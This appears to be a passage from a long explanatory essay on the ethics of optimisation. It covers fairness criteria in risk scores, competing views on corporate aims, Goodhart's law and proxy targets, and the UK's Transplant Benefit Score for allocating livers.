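ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who did not. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at roughly the same rate. Both sets of figures were correct. The groups' different base rates explain part of the gap. Combined with the PPV and FNR from the invented example, they would give false-positive rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The base rates are uncertain, because the data recorded new charges, not new crimes, and police may arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour.

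The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula above in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). She concluded that when base rates differ, an imperfect test with equal predictive value cannot have equal error rates of both kinds. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, who also devised the model of moreish content, proved a similar result for scores. Suppose scores are calibrated, meaning that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every score in each group. The average score in a group must then equal its base rate. If people who reoffend have an average score of x and the rest have an average of y, then:

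px + (1 − p)y = p

We might want x and y to be the same in both groups, so that people who behave alike get similar scores on average. But with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the only values that satisfy both equations are x = 1 and y = 0, which require perfect prediction. Better data can reduce the conflict, but only perfect prediction or equal base rates would remove it.

These results don't show that fairness is impossible, because some of the criteria may not be requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a program that predicts coin tosses for people in two rooms, using the exact weighting of each coin. Suppose half the coins in one room have an 80 per cent chance of heads and half have a 20 per cent chance, while in the other room the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. If the program predicts heads whenever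 heads is more likely, it will be wrong about roughly 20 per cent of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40 per cent of those in the second. It has treated nobody unfairly, so unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Hedden argues that of the usual criteria, only calibration passes this kind of test.

This argument is persuasive about coins, but a defendant's record may partly reflect where the police patrol, and a false prediction about him can put him in jail. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that predictive value concerns what a court should believe, while error rates bear on how it should act. She thinks a difference between groups in the balance of the two kinds of error suggests unfairness but doesn't prove it. That seems right, and a false-positive rate of 45 per cent in one group and 23 per cent in the other is a good reason to investigate the data and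 the threshold.

Calibrated scores can still be unfair. A lender could score every applicant by the average repayment rate in their district. If Black and white residents of each district repay at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both races, even if the lender ignored better information in order to refuse loans in mostly Black districts.

Requiring equal false-positive rates can also have a serious drawback. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated the decision to detain defendants as one of maximising public safety. Without a fairness constraint, the best policy used one risk threshold for everyone. Several common fairness constraints, including equal false-positive rates, required different thresholds for different races. A court using those thresholds would detain some defendants and release others with the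 same estimated risk, which many people would also call unfair.

Such a constraint also doesn't protect individuals in the way that Nozick's rights do. In the invented example, the court could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly flagging another 160 people in the second group, which would help nobody in the first. A right not to be jailed on weak evidence would limit what the court could do to each defendant, regardless of the group averages. The court could also make false positives much less harmful to people in either group by offering flagged defendants help instead of jailing them.

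## What an organisation may aim at

A court that decides whom to detain should be impartial between the people who come before it, but most organisations openly favour some people over others. A bakery works mainly for its owners, a trade union bargains for its members, and a charity for the blind spends nothing on the deaf. If a gain counts the same whoever receives it, as utilitarians believe, this partiality needs a justification.

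One justification for a manager serving the owners' interests is that they hired her to do so and she agreed. But owners can't authorise her to do anything they may not do themselves, so their consent doesn't settle what the business owes to outsiders.

An organisation's social role can also justify its aims. We expect a doctor to look after her own patients, and would think badly of her if she left the ward mid-shift to treat needier strangers. But the role itself must be worth having, since a gang's debt collector has a role too.

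The third is that everyone may do better overall if each organisation pursues a limited aim, much as trials may reach the truth more often when each side has its own lawyer. Whether this is true depends on the facts, and it doesn't justify an organisation in pursuing its aim when doing so makes the whole system work worse. For example, a factory's owners may all agree to dump waste in a river, but the system may still be worse for it.

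### Profit within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument from consent in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners and so should run the business as they wish, which will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's own interests require is, in Friedman's view, spending other people's money. Shareholders, customers or employees would otherwise have had that money, and could have spent it on the same cause if they had wanted to.

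Friedman compares an executive's spending on social aims to taxation. The executive decides whom to tax, how much and for what purpose, although nobody elected him. In Friedman's view, people who want companies to spend more on a social aim should persuade their fellow citizens to vote for it. The executive is also unlikely to choose well, because knowing how to make and sell a product does not qualify him to judge whether holding down its price will reduce inflation or just cause shortages.

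The doctrine is less strict than its critics sometimes suggest. It allows a company to improve its town if that helps it recruit staff, and it allows a sole proprietor to spend his own money on any cause he likes.

The comparison with taxation works well against executives who give away shareholders' money, but less well when a company causes harm, because a factory that pollutes for profit also imposes a burden on people who never agreed to it. Friedman could answer that legislators should decide how much pollution to allow, and that a company has done its part if it obeys them. That answer works where the law is good, but legislators can be slow, companies lobby them, and the damage may fall in another country. Some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are also hard to turn into law.

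### When profit and harm come together

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree with Friedman that managers of many public companies should serve the shareholders, but deny that shareholders want only money. Some people pay extra for free-range chicken or an electric car because they care about the effects of what they buy. They may want the companies they own to act the same way.

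Friedman's followers can reply that companies should make the money and leave shareholders to spend it on good causes. Whether this works depends on whether the shareholders can undo the harm. Hart and Zingales compare two ways of running a company:

| | Profit | Damage to other people | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |

Suppose a dirty method earns a company $50 more than a clean one. If shareholders could repair the damage for $40, the company should choose the dirty method, because shareholders could pay for the repair and still be $10 better off. If the repair would cost $60 or more, the extra profit would not cover it. Profit and harm are then inseparable, and the company itself has to prevent the damage. Similarly, a Walmart shareholder who is worried about mass shootings may achieve more by stopping Walmart from selling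 high-capacity magazines than by giving her dividend to a gun-control campaign.

Suppose each shareholder gives other people's losses a weight of λ, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them as much as his or her own. A shareholder will vote for the clean method if:

100 > 150 − 60λ

A shareholder votes for the clean method when λ, the weight she gives a stranger's dollar relative to her own, is above 5/6. If she counts a stranger's dollar as worth 90 cents of her own, she votes for the clean method, but at 80 cents she votes for the dirty one. A board that maximised market value would choose the dirty method even if every shareholder opposed it.

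Takeovers can have the same result. Suppose the board has chosen the clean method, so the company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that anyone who refuses to sell will later have to accept a price based on $110. Each small shareholder knows that one refusal will almost certainly not stop the bid, so even those who oppose pollution sell. The bidder then switches to the dirty method, which makes the company worth $150, and gains $30. Nobody has a similar incentive to clean up a dirty company, because it would cost $150 to buy and then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". They acknowledge that American law now makes such bids much harder. They suggest that shareholders should vote on company policy, since a vote does not favour either method in this way.

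Their model assumes that people care about harm only when they feel responsible for it. As evidence that people avoid such responsibility, they cite an experiment in which 10 to 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after a warning that the visitor might be a fundraiser. That fits the assumption, but avoiding a fundraiser is quite different from owning shares. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) point to shareholders who now press companies to take environmental and social action that may lower the companies' market value. This is more direct evidence that some investors want things besides money, though the most active investors may not be typical.

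Voting gives no say to the people who suffer the damage. Rich investors have more votes than poor ones. In this example, holders of most of the shares would have to care about strangers almost as much as themselves. Majority votes on three or more policies can be inconsistent. If a company gives up its dirty method, a dirtier competitor may take its customers, so total damage could rise. Hart and Zingales do not decide whether it is acceptable for a company to do harm that others would do if it didn't. Their proposal is more convincing as an account of what managers owe to shareholders than of what a company owes to everyone else.

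### One aim or several

Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profit and jobs. One plan would earn $10 million and keep 200 jobs, and another would earn $8 million and keep 260. The instruction gives her no way to choose between them. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that managers who must maximise several things have, in effect, no objective.

A weighted sum would give the manager one. If the board counted each job as worth $40,000, the second plan would score $18.4 million and the first $18 million. So Jensen's point about logic applies only when nobody has set the weights. His point about accountability is more serious. Without weights, the manager can excuse low profits by pointing to the jobs she saved, and job losses by pointing to profits. Jensen wanted managers to maximise the company's total long-run value, including its debt and shares. They would treat employees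 and customers well as far as that increased this value, and governments would deal with monopoly and harm to outsiders.

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman is the best-known advocate of the alternative, stakeholder theory. On this view, managers must take account of the legitimate interests of everyone who can affect the company or be affected by it. *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) describes business as putting together a deal from which suppliers, customers, employees, communities and shareholders all keep gaining. Profit results from managing these relationships well. A group that keeps losing will leave, or ask politicians to intervene.

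Freeman and colleagues argue that a single objective makes management harder, because nobody can work out how hiring a human resources director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price. They also think that managers who believe they have duties only to shareholders will find it easier to excuse harming workers and suppliers. They mention the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, but accept that defenders of the shareholder view deplore them too. The scandals are weak evidence against that view, since the managers also deceived their shareholders.

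They were replying to Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who had defended a position close to Jensen's. Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply*, answered that advocates of stakeholder theory criticise the shareholder view without offering an alternative that evidence could support. The theory does offer little guidance on how to choose when one group must lose. Freeman and colleagues want managers to resolve such conflicts pragmatically, in ways that may differ between companies. A board that wants a fair deal may be able to use this approach, but if a board favours itself, it is hard to show that it has broken any rule.

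An organisation can hold managers to several aims if somebody sets the weights or minimum standards in advance. A board could require a manager to maximise profit with no more than a set number of injuries a year, and check both figures. But a board that sets its own standards can also lower them.

### Profiting from market failure

The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that companies may seek profit because doing so tends to make the market as a whole efficient. Economists have proved that markets produce Pareto optimal outcomes under certain conditions, which include perfect competition, full information and no uncompensated effects on outsiders. When one of these conditions fails, which economists call a market failure, Heath's justification does not cover profit made by exploiting the failure, even if that profit is legal. For example, a dealer who conceals a car's faults gets the price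 of a sound car for a bad one.

We can now compare how the views apply to the choice between the clean and dirty methods, assuming both are legal and the damage cannot be repaired for less than $60.

| View | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Friedman | Use the dirty method, unless the owners object or ethical custom forbids it |
| Jensen | Use the dirty method, unless the damage would reduce the company's long-run value |
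| Hart and Zingales | Use whichever method the shareholders vote for |
| Freeman and colleagues | Probably use the clean method, since an extra $50 can't compensate neighbours for losing $60 |
| Heath | Use the clean method, because the extra profit comes from uncompensated harm |

Heath's approach protects the neighbours without relying on the shareholders' kindness. But *What’s the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that the approach would not rule out serious harm even in perfectly competitive markets. For instance, a factory could lose its customers to a better one, leaving its workers destitute. The outcome might still be Pareto optimal if helping the workers would make someone else worse off.

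The article's other objection is that in real markets the approach requires managers to do either too much, if they must achieve efficiency, or too little, if they give up that goal. Correcting one market failure can also make another worse. For example, if a polluting monopoly stops exploiting its monopoly and cuts its prices, it will sell more and so pollute more. Heath's approach is therefore most useful in simple cases, such as the concealed faults in the car.

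A manager who gives up profit on these grounds may also lose her job. According to Mejia and Mass, Heath's 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists* extends the approach from managers to everyone who acts in a capitalist economy. Shareholders would then presumably do wrong by dismissing her for refusing to exploit a market failure.

### What the signatories of the 2019 pledge did

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. More than 180 chief executives committed to delivering value to all stakeholders. The association had previously held that corporations exist mainly to serve shareholders.

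In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2020) doubted that the signatories meant to change anything. They argued that chief executives who intended to change their companies' purpose would at least have consulted their boards. Of the 48 companies that answered their enquiries, 47 said the board had not approved the decision to sign.

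Bebchuk and Tallarita then looked for changes in the companies' documents, as Fortune (2021) reported. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examines governance guidelines, bylaws and the statements that companies send to shareholders before annual meetings. Companies that had revised their guidelines had generally not improved the position of stakeholders, and most had kept a commitment to put shareholders first. The great majority of the statements to shareholders did not mention the pledge.

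One reply is that the signatories already treated their stakeholders well and were only describing what they did. That may be true of some, but then the pledge promised no improvement. Another reply is that conduct matters more than documents. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and they scored better on their treatment of employees, human rights and emissions. However, they already scored better when they signed, which suggests that somewhat different companies chose to sign and does not show that signing changed them.

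The wording of the pledge would have made it hard to break. Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, told Fortune that a commitment to deliver value to all stakeholders was too generic to benefit them. The pledge also contains no weights for the different stakeholders, so a company could cite it to support either the plan with more profit or the plan with more jobs.

### What the law requires of directors

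Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may benefit employees or the public if doing so also serves shareholders in some reasonable way. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled on a dispute between eBay, a minority shareholder in the website Craigslist, and the site's founder and its chief executive, who together controlled the company. They had adopted a takeover defence partly to protect the site's culture of community service. The court struck down the defence and held that a for-profit company could not openly adopt a policy of not maximising its economic value for shareholders.

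In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors a lot of freedom. Judges will not normally overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and no conflict of interest. Martin Shkreli, whose company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, claimed that Delaware law obliged him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have kept the price down to protect the company's reputation without fear of a lawsuit. So the law seems to restrict the reasons directors give more than the decisions they make. The law is stricter when a company is up for sale, because directors must usually seek the best price.

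In the United Kingdom, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its members, who are normally its shareholders. They must also "have regard" to the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, among other things. This is close to Jensen's position, because directors must consider these interests but their aim is still to benefit the members. If a company has other purposes, its directors must pursue those instead of, or as well as, the members' benefit.

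A benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' returns. In Delaware, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law sets no weights for these, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. Hart and Zingales doubt that founders can write missions that are both flexible and enforceable, since courts rarely overrule directors even when profit is the only aim.

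OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation and the company share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

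Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, on questions of safety and security the directors must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is more definite than a general duty to balance interests, but somebody still has to decide which questions count, and the date of a product launch may affect both safety and revenue. The structure was less than a year old in early October 2026. When the company delays a product, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the directors put the mission first or feared that an accident would reduce profits.

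### Hospitals, charities and public agencies

Friedman thought that the manager of a hospital or school set up for charitable purposes should aim to provide the service its founders had in mind, rather than to make a profit. Money is then a constraint, as it was for the bus agency that maximised access within its budget. A non-profit hospital, for example, may charge enough for knee operations to keep an unprofitable emergency department open.

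A for-profit hospital has less freedom than a bakery in how it makes money. Customers can judge a loaf for themselves, but a patient who is told she needs a scan usually has to trust the hospital that will charge her for it. On Heath's view, the hospital may not exploit her ignorance to sell her a scan she doesn't need.

A charity is justified in favouring the people its stated purpose covers, because donors gave their money for that purpose. But those people usually don't pay for what they get, so they can't show dissatisfaction by taking their money elsewhere, and the charity has no share price. Hart and Zingales observe that founders of charitable foundations often protect their aims by appointing like-minded trustees, who then choose their own successors. They think this usually works because foundations mainly decide where money should go. In a company, the same arrangement could keep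 incompetent managers in place. Even in a charity, trustees may remain loyal to a purpose after the need for it has gone.

Friedman's objection about taxation does not apply to a public agency that spends money as elected legislators have instructed. But the agency has no owners whose wishes could justify an aim of its own, and citizens who dislike what it does cannot sell their stake as shareholders can. A national health service may favour its own residents over people abroad, because it was set up to serve them, but it must not favour the residents who complain most.

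The planners of the new clinic might therefore have less authority than they suppose. If the law requires them to improve access but does not set the weight for a visit by someone with no other clinic, they are in much the same position as Friedman's executive. Whatever value of w they choose, they will be deciding who gains and loses from public money, and nobody elected them to do that. They could at least publish the weight and ask the minister or the district council to approve it before they choose a site.

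## When the measured target differs from the good it stands for

The minister's approval would settle the value of w, but the clinic's planners would still be counting visits, when the health service presumably wants people to be healthier. Visits are a proxy for health, meaning something measurable that stands in for what matters. A clinic could raise its count by calling healthy patients back for needless check-ups.

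An objective can therefore fail in two ways. The planners might choose the wrong good, for example by aiming at the district's total health when they should also care about who gets it. Or they might choose the right good but a poor proxy for it. They can tell these mistakes apart by asking whether a complaint about their decision would remain if they could measure their chosen good perfectly. If it wouldn't, the problem was the proxy. If it would, they have probably chosen the wrong good, and better data won't help.

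### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about links between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which had looked stable until governments based monetary policy on them. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Her version is too strong, since many measures remain useful as targets, and it doesn't explain why measures fail.

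Selection alone can make a score misleading, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the planners score a large number of sites, and each score S is the site's true value T plus an error E:

S = T + E

Values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and equal variance (a measure of spread). A score of 10 therefore means that a site looks 10 points better than average. Since T and E have the same distribution, neither is likely to make up more of the 10 than the other. On average each contributes half, so the site is worth 5. The general rule is:

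average T for a given S = S × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

The errors cancel out across all the sites, but not among the highest-scoring ones, because overestimated sites are more likely to score highly. The planners should therefore expect the top-scoring site to turn out slightly worse than estimated.

If every score is equally unreliable, halving them all leaves the order unchanged, so the top site is still the best choice. The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the planners know another site well, so that the variance of its error is a quarter of the variance in true value. If it scores 8, it is worth 8/1.25 = 6.4 on average, which is more than the top site's 5. An optimiser that used the raw scores would choose the wrong site.

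Acting on a measure can also destroy the pattern that made it informative. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, describes a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients with asthma. Their risk was lower only because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could do without intensive care would have put these patients in danger. Someone noticed the problem before any hospital used the model.

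People also respond to being measured. If a health service ranked surgeons by their patients' survival rate, a surgeon could rise in the ranking by turning away the sickest patients. This is gaming if she does it to improve her rank, but she might do the same because she has become more cautious. Collecting more data, which might help with noisy scores, would not solve this problem. The health service would have to adjust for how ill each surgeon's patients were, or stop using the ranking to reward anyone. Similarly, an online platform can increase engagement by making its feed harder to leave.

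### Cost in place of need

The American algorithm that predicted patients' costs to decide who should get extra care is a clear case of a poor proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were automatically considered for the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

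The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of its accuracy would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, largely because they got less care, so even perfect predictions of cost would have left the bias in place.

The researchers then trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when a model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on a target that combined health and cost. With that target, the amount by which Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent.

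This is strong evidence that the choice of target can matter more than the quality of the predictions. But the new target was still a proxy. Doctors can record a chronic condition only if they see the patient, so people with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. The sickest patients also do not always benefit most from extra help.

### How the UK ranks liver patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, had 781 people on its liver waiting list on 31 March 2025. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals for deciding who gets a liver. Need puts the sickest patient first. Utility favours whoever would live longest with the new liver, and benefit favours whoever would gain the most extra life from it. Each goal can select a different person, as these invented patients show:

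| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Tom | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Sue | 2 | 10 | 8 |

Ivy has the greatest need, Tom would live longest with the liver, and Sue would benefit most.

Until 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a recipient mainly by need. In November 2013 a working group began to look for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended allocating livers by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in simulations a benefit model reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life.

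The National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018. When a liver becomes available, a formula calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible patient from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor (*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*). The score is how long the patient is predicted to live with that liver, minus how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

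The score does not decide every case. Children and people whose liver has suddenly failed have priority over most adults. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, about half the total, go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The score for patients without cancer used to count whether they were in hospital, which could have given doctors a reason to admit them. NHS Blood and Transplant removed this factor in May 2023, though gaming may not have been the reason.

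### What a five-year limit leaves out

The score counts only the days a patient would live within the next five years. The developers chose this period because longer follow-up data were not readily available. In 2015 a patient group warned through official channels that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people, who lose more years when they die. Narayanan and colleagues point out that neither the first version of the formula nor the 2022 revision fixed this.

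In 2024 researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients of the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, filling gaps in the records with representative synthetic data. The table gives the median score for each age group.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |

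The two groups were equally ill by the UK's standard measure of liver disease. Yet some older patients could expect an offer before they were ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger ones had to become extremely ill first. The researchers warned that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

Nobody can score more than about 1,826 days (five years), and most transplant patients come close to that. The groups' predicted survival therefore differs by only 26 days with a transplant, compared with 598 days without one. In practice the score mainly measures need, although its designers meant it to measure something else as well.

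A longer horizon could reverse the order. The next table uses the median scores for the first five years and a survival rate of 85 per cent five years after a transplant. The other later figures are invented. Suppose the 85 per cent rate applies to both groups, and that after those five years the older survivors live another 10 years on average and the younger ones another 30. Suppose also that without a transplant, none of the older patients would survive five years, but 20 per cent of the younger ones would and would then live another five.

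| Years of life | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the first five years | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Later years with a transplant | 8.5 | 25.5 |
| Later years without one | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lifetime gain | 12.1 | 26.4 |

The younger patients rank higher if their survivors live more than about 13 years longer. A ten-year limit would probably not reverse the order, because most survivors in both groups would live through the extra five years. Predictions for later decades would be much less certain, but leaving those decades out treats them as worth nothing.

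PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, asked for more emphasis on survival beyond the fifth year and for the score to include quality of life, as QALYs do. One patient got a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list. They had become too ill to work and described that time as existing rather than living, but a score based only on survival counts those years as a success.

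### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The best defence of the scheme is that fewer people died waiting for a liver in its first two years. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, compared the periods before and after the scheme began. They also found that patients survived longer from the day they joined the waiting list, and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, after which death rates on the list became similar across age groups. Someone who puts need first could see that shift as a correction rather than a bias.

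This comparison cannot show that the benefit formula caused the improvement, because the UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and better estimates of need explain the change. Later results are also less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The figure has since ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

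NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The evidence on deaths suggests the scheme is achieving the second aim, but it doesn't show whether patients have gained more years over their lifetimes. The five-year score cannot show that either.

The formula also predicted, implausibly, that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, probably because the two predictions came from different sources of data. For most of the score's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through it. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022.

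### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) publicised the review's survey of patients and their families in March. PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease PSC, describes the September draft recommendations in its response, *NLOS*. The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical factors as well as the risk of death. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients with some diagnoses would get extra points, everyone could calculate their own score, and patients could appeal against their priority.

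By December 2025 the committee had finished, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2024 study of age. In a paper for the scheme's advisory group late that year, NHS Blood and Transplant still listed evaluating and implementing any required changes among its recent and future work. The final recommendations may differ from the draft. Implementation could also be slow, as PSC Support complained that earlier changes to the scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years after everyone had agreed on them.

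### Which faults are ethical

If NHS Blood and Transplant could predict perfectly how long every patient would live with and without a transplant, the measurement fault over cancer would disappear. If the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, the five-year limit is also a measurement fault and would disappear too, because the score could then count every year.

Even perfect predictions would not show that lifetime years are the right aim. A score that counted them would give lower priority to anyone with a shorter life ahead, including many people who are poor or disabled. It would usually favour women over men. It could also leave a 65-year-old with months to live behind a long line of 30-year-olds who could safely wait. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, a survey of medical staff, patients and others, notes that people define benefit in different ways, so agreeing to aim for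 benefit does not settle what a score should count.

In its 2015 warning, the patient group also argued that younger patients have not yet had the chance to live their lives. Philosophers call this the "fair innings" argument. It supports helping the young even when they would gain no more years than the old. Suppose a 30-year-old with a second illness would gain five years from a liver and a healthy 60-year-old would gain 15. Fair innings favours the 30-year-old, even though counting years would favour the 60-year-old. Fair innings seems the better reason to give age some weight, because it doesn't penalise people for having a short life ahead. It resembles prioritarianism applied to whole lives. Followed strictly, though, it would rank a patient of 30 above one of 31, which few people would accept.

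The NHS already treats age as relevant in some cases. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that in December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced it would give children much higher priority when a suitable adult heart becomes available. Doctors and families had complained that children waited five times longer than adults. They were objecting to unequal waiting, so the change does not show that the NHS now accepts fair innings.

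Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the Financial Times that patients found the age bias particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older patients' disease more often resulted from choices such as drinking. Even if that is true on average, age is a bad test of responsibility, since some older patients have inherited diseases and some younger ones drink. Ranking patients directly by responsibility would require doctors to judge how freely each person chose to drink, which they are in no position to do. It would also be odd to penalise drinkers but not people who had injured themselves skiing. Predicting that a patient will start drinking again and damage the new liver is different, because it is about how much the transplant would help, not who is to blame, but it can still be unfair if it relies on what similar people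 have done.

The draft review would have changed the aim as well as the measurement. A longer horizon would have made the score a better measure of benefit, while a score based on need would no longer have had benefit as its main goal. Need is easier to measure, because doctors can predict deaths on the waiting list more reliably than survival after a transplant, but that is a weak reason to choose it over benefit. A change to need would also not by itself end the dispute about age, because if older patients really have 263 days left and younger ones 861, an accurate measure of need would still put the older patients first.

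### Whether to rank people by predictions at all

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Narayanan, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Solon Barocas, criticises algorithms that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions about them on those predictions. It argues that the same flaws recur in criminal justice, hiring, welfare and other fields. One is that what an algorithm predicts can differ from what its users care about, as when five-year survival is used to measure years of life. Another is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A court may correctly predict that a defendant will miss his hearing, but paying his bus fare could be a better response than jailing him. The paper also argues that social outcomes are hard to predict, that people change their behaviour in response to the algorithm, and that those it judges often have no effective way to contest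 the result. It concludes that many of these systems are illegitimate unless their developers can answer such objections.

The liver score avoids some of these problems. It compares survival with and without the transplant, so it is at least designed to predict the effect of the decision. Health is also often easier to predict than crime. Someone has to choose among the patients quickly, and refusing to rank them would not increase the supply of livers. Narayanan and colleagues accept all this and don't reject using an algorithm here. The older regional system also used a formula, though a much simpler one.

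Their objection about contesting decisions is stronger here. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that the score would decide her place in the queue. She learned her doctors could not override it and she had no right of appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the score, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Yet she discovered the age bias by entering figures into a web app built by a surgeon and his team. An appeal could correct errors in individual cases but would not change the general rule.

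Narayanan and colleagues also argue that predictive algorithms favour utilitarian ethics, because totals are easier to calculate than what people deserve. The temptation to maximise totals is real, but officials can resist it. One remedy that Narayanan and colleagues suggest for the age bias is a constraint on the ages of the people who receive livers. The same calculation would then maximise total benefit only within that constraint.

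### Adopting the measure as the goal

A surgeon who turns away sick patients to protect her ranking still knows that the ranking is not the same as good surgery. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a more thorough failure in *Value Capture* (2024). People begin with rich values that might be hard to put into words. An institution or a device offers a simplified version, usually a number, and they start to think in terms of that instead. Someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps, even when a swim or a night's sleep would do more good. Applicants to American law schools once had to consider which kind of school suited them, but after a magazine began to publish rankings, many aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

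Besides inaccurate measures, Nguyen is concerned about people adopting an institution's number as their own goal. Institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to everyone, so they leave out whatever depends on a particular person or place. People who adopt such a number in effect let someone else, who designed it for another purpose, decide what matters in their lives.

A simple target can also help. A man who hated exercise may find that counting steps gets him out of the house, and he may come to enjoy walking. Nguyen's argument is strongest where people can no longer question whether the target is still good for them. It does not show how often people lose that ability, and someone who has changed her goals may have had good reasons.

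An organisation can make the same mistake. Suppose the new clinic runs a vaccination campaign and visits fall by a fifth because fewer people get ill. The manager should be pleased, but may cancel the campaign if they have forgotten why the planners counted visits and come to see visits as the clinic's purpose.

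## Deciding while unsure which moral view is right

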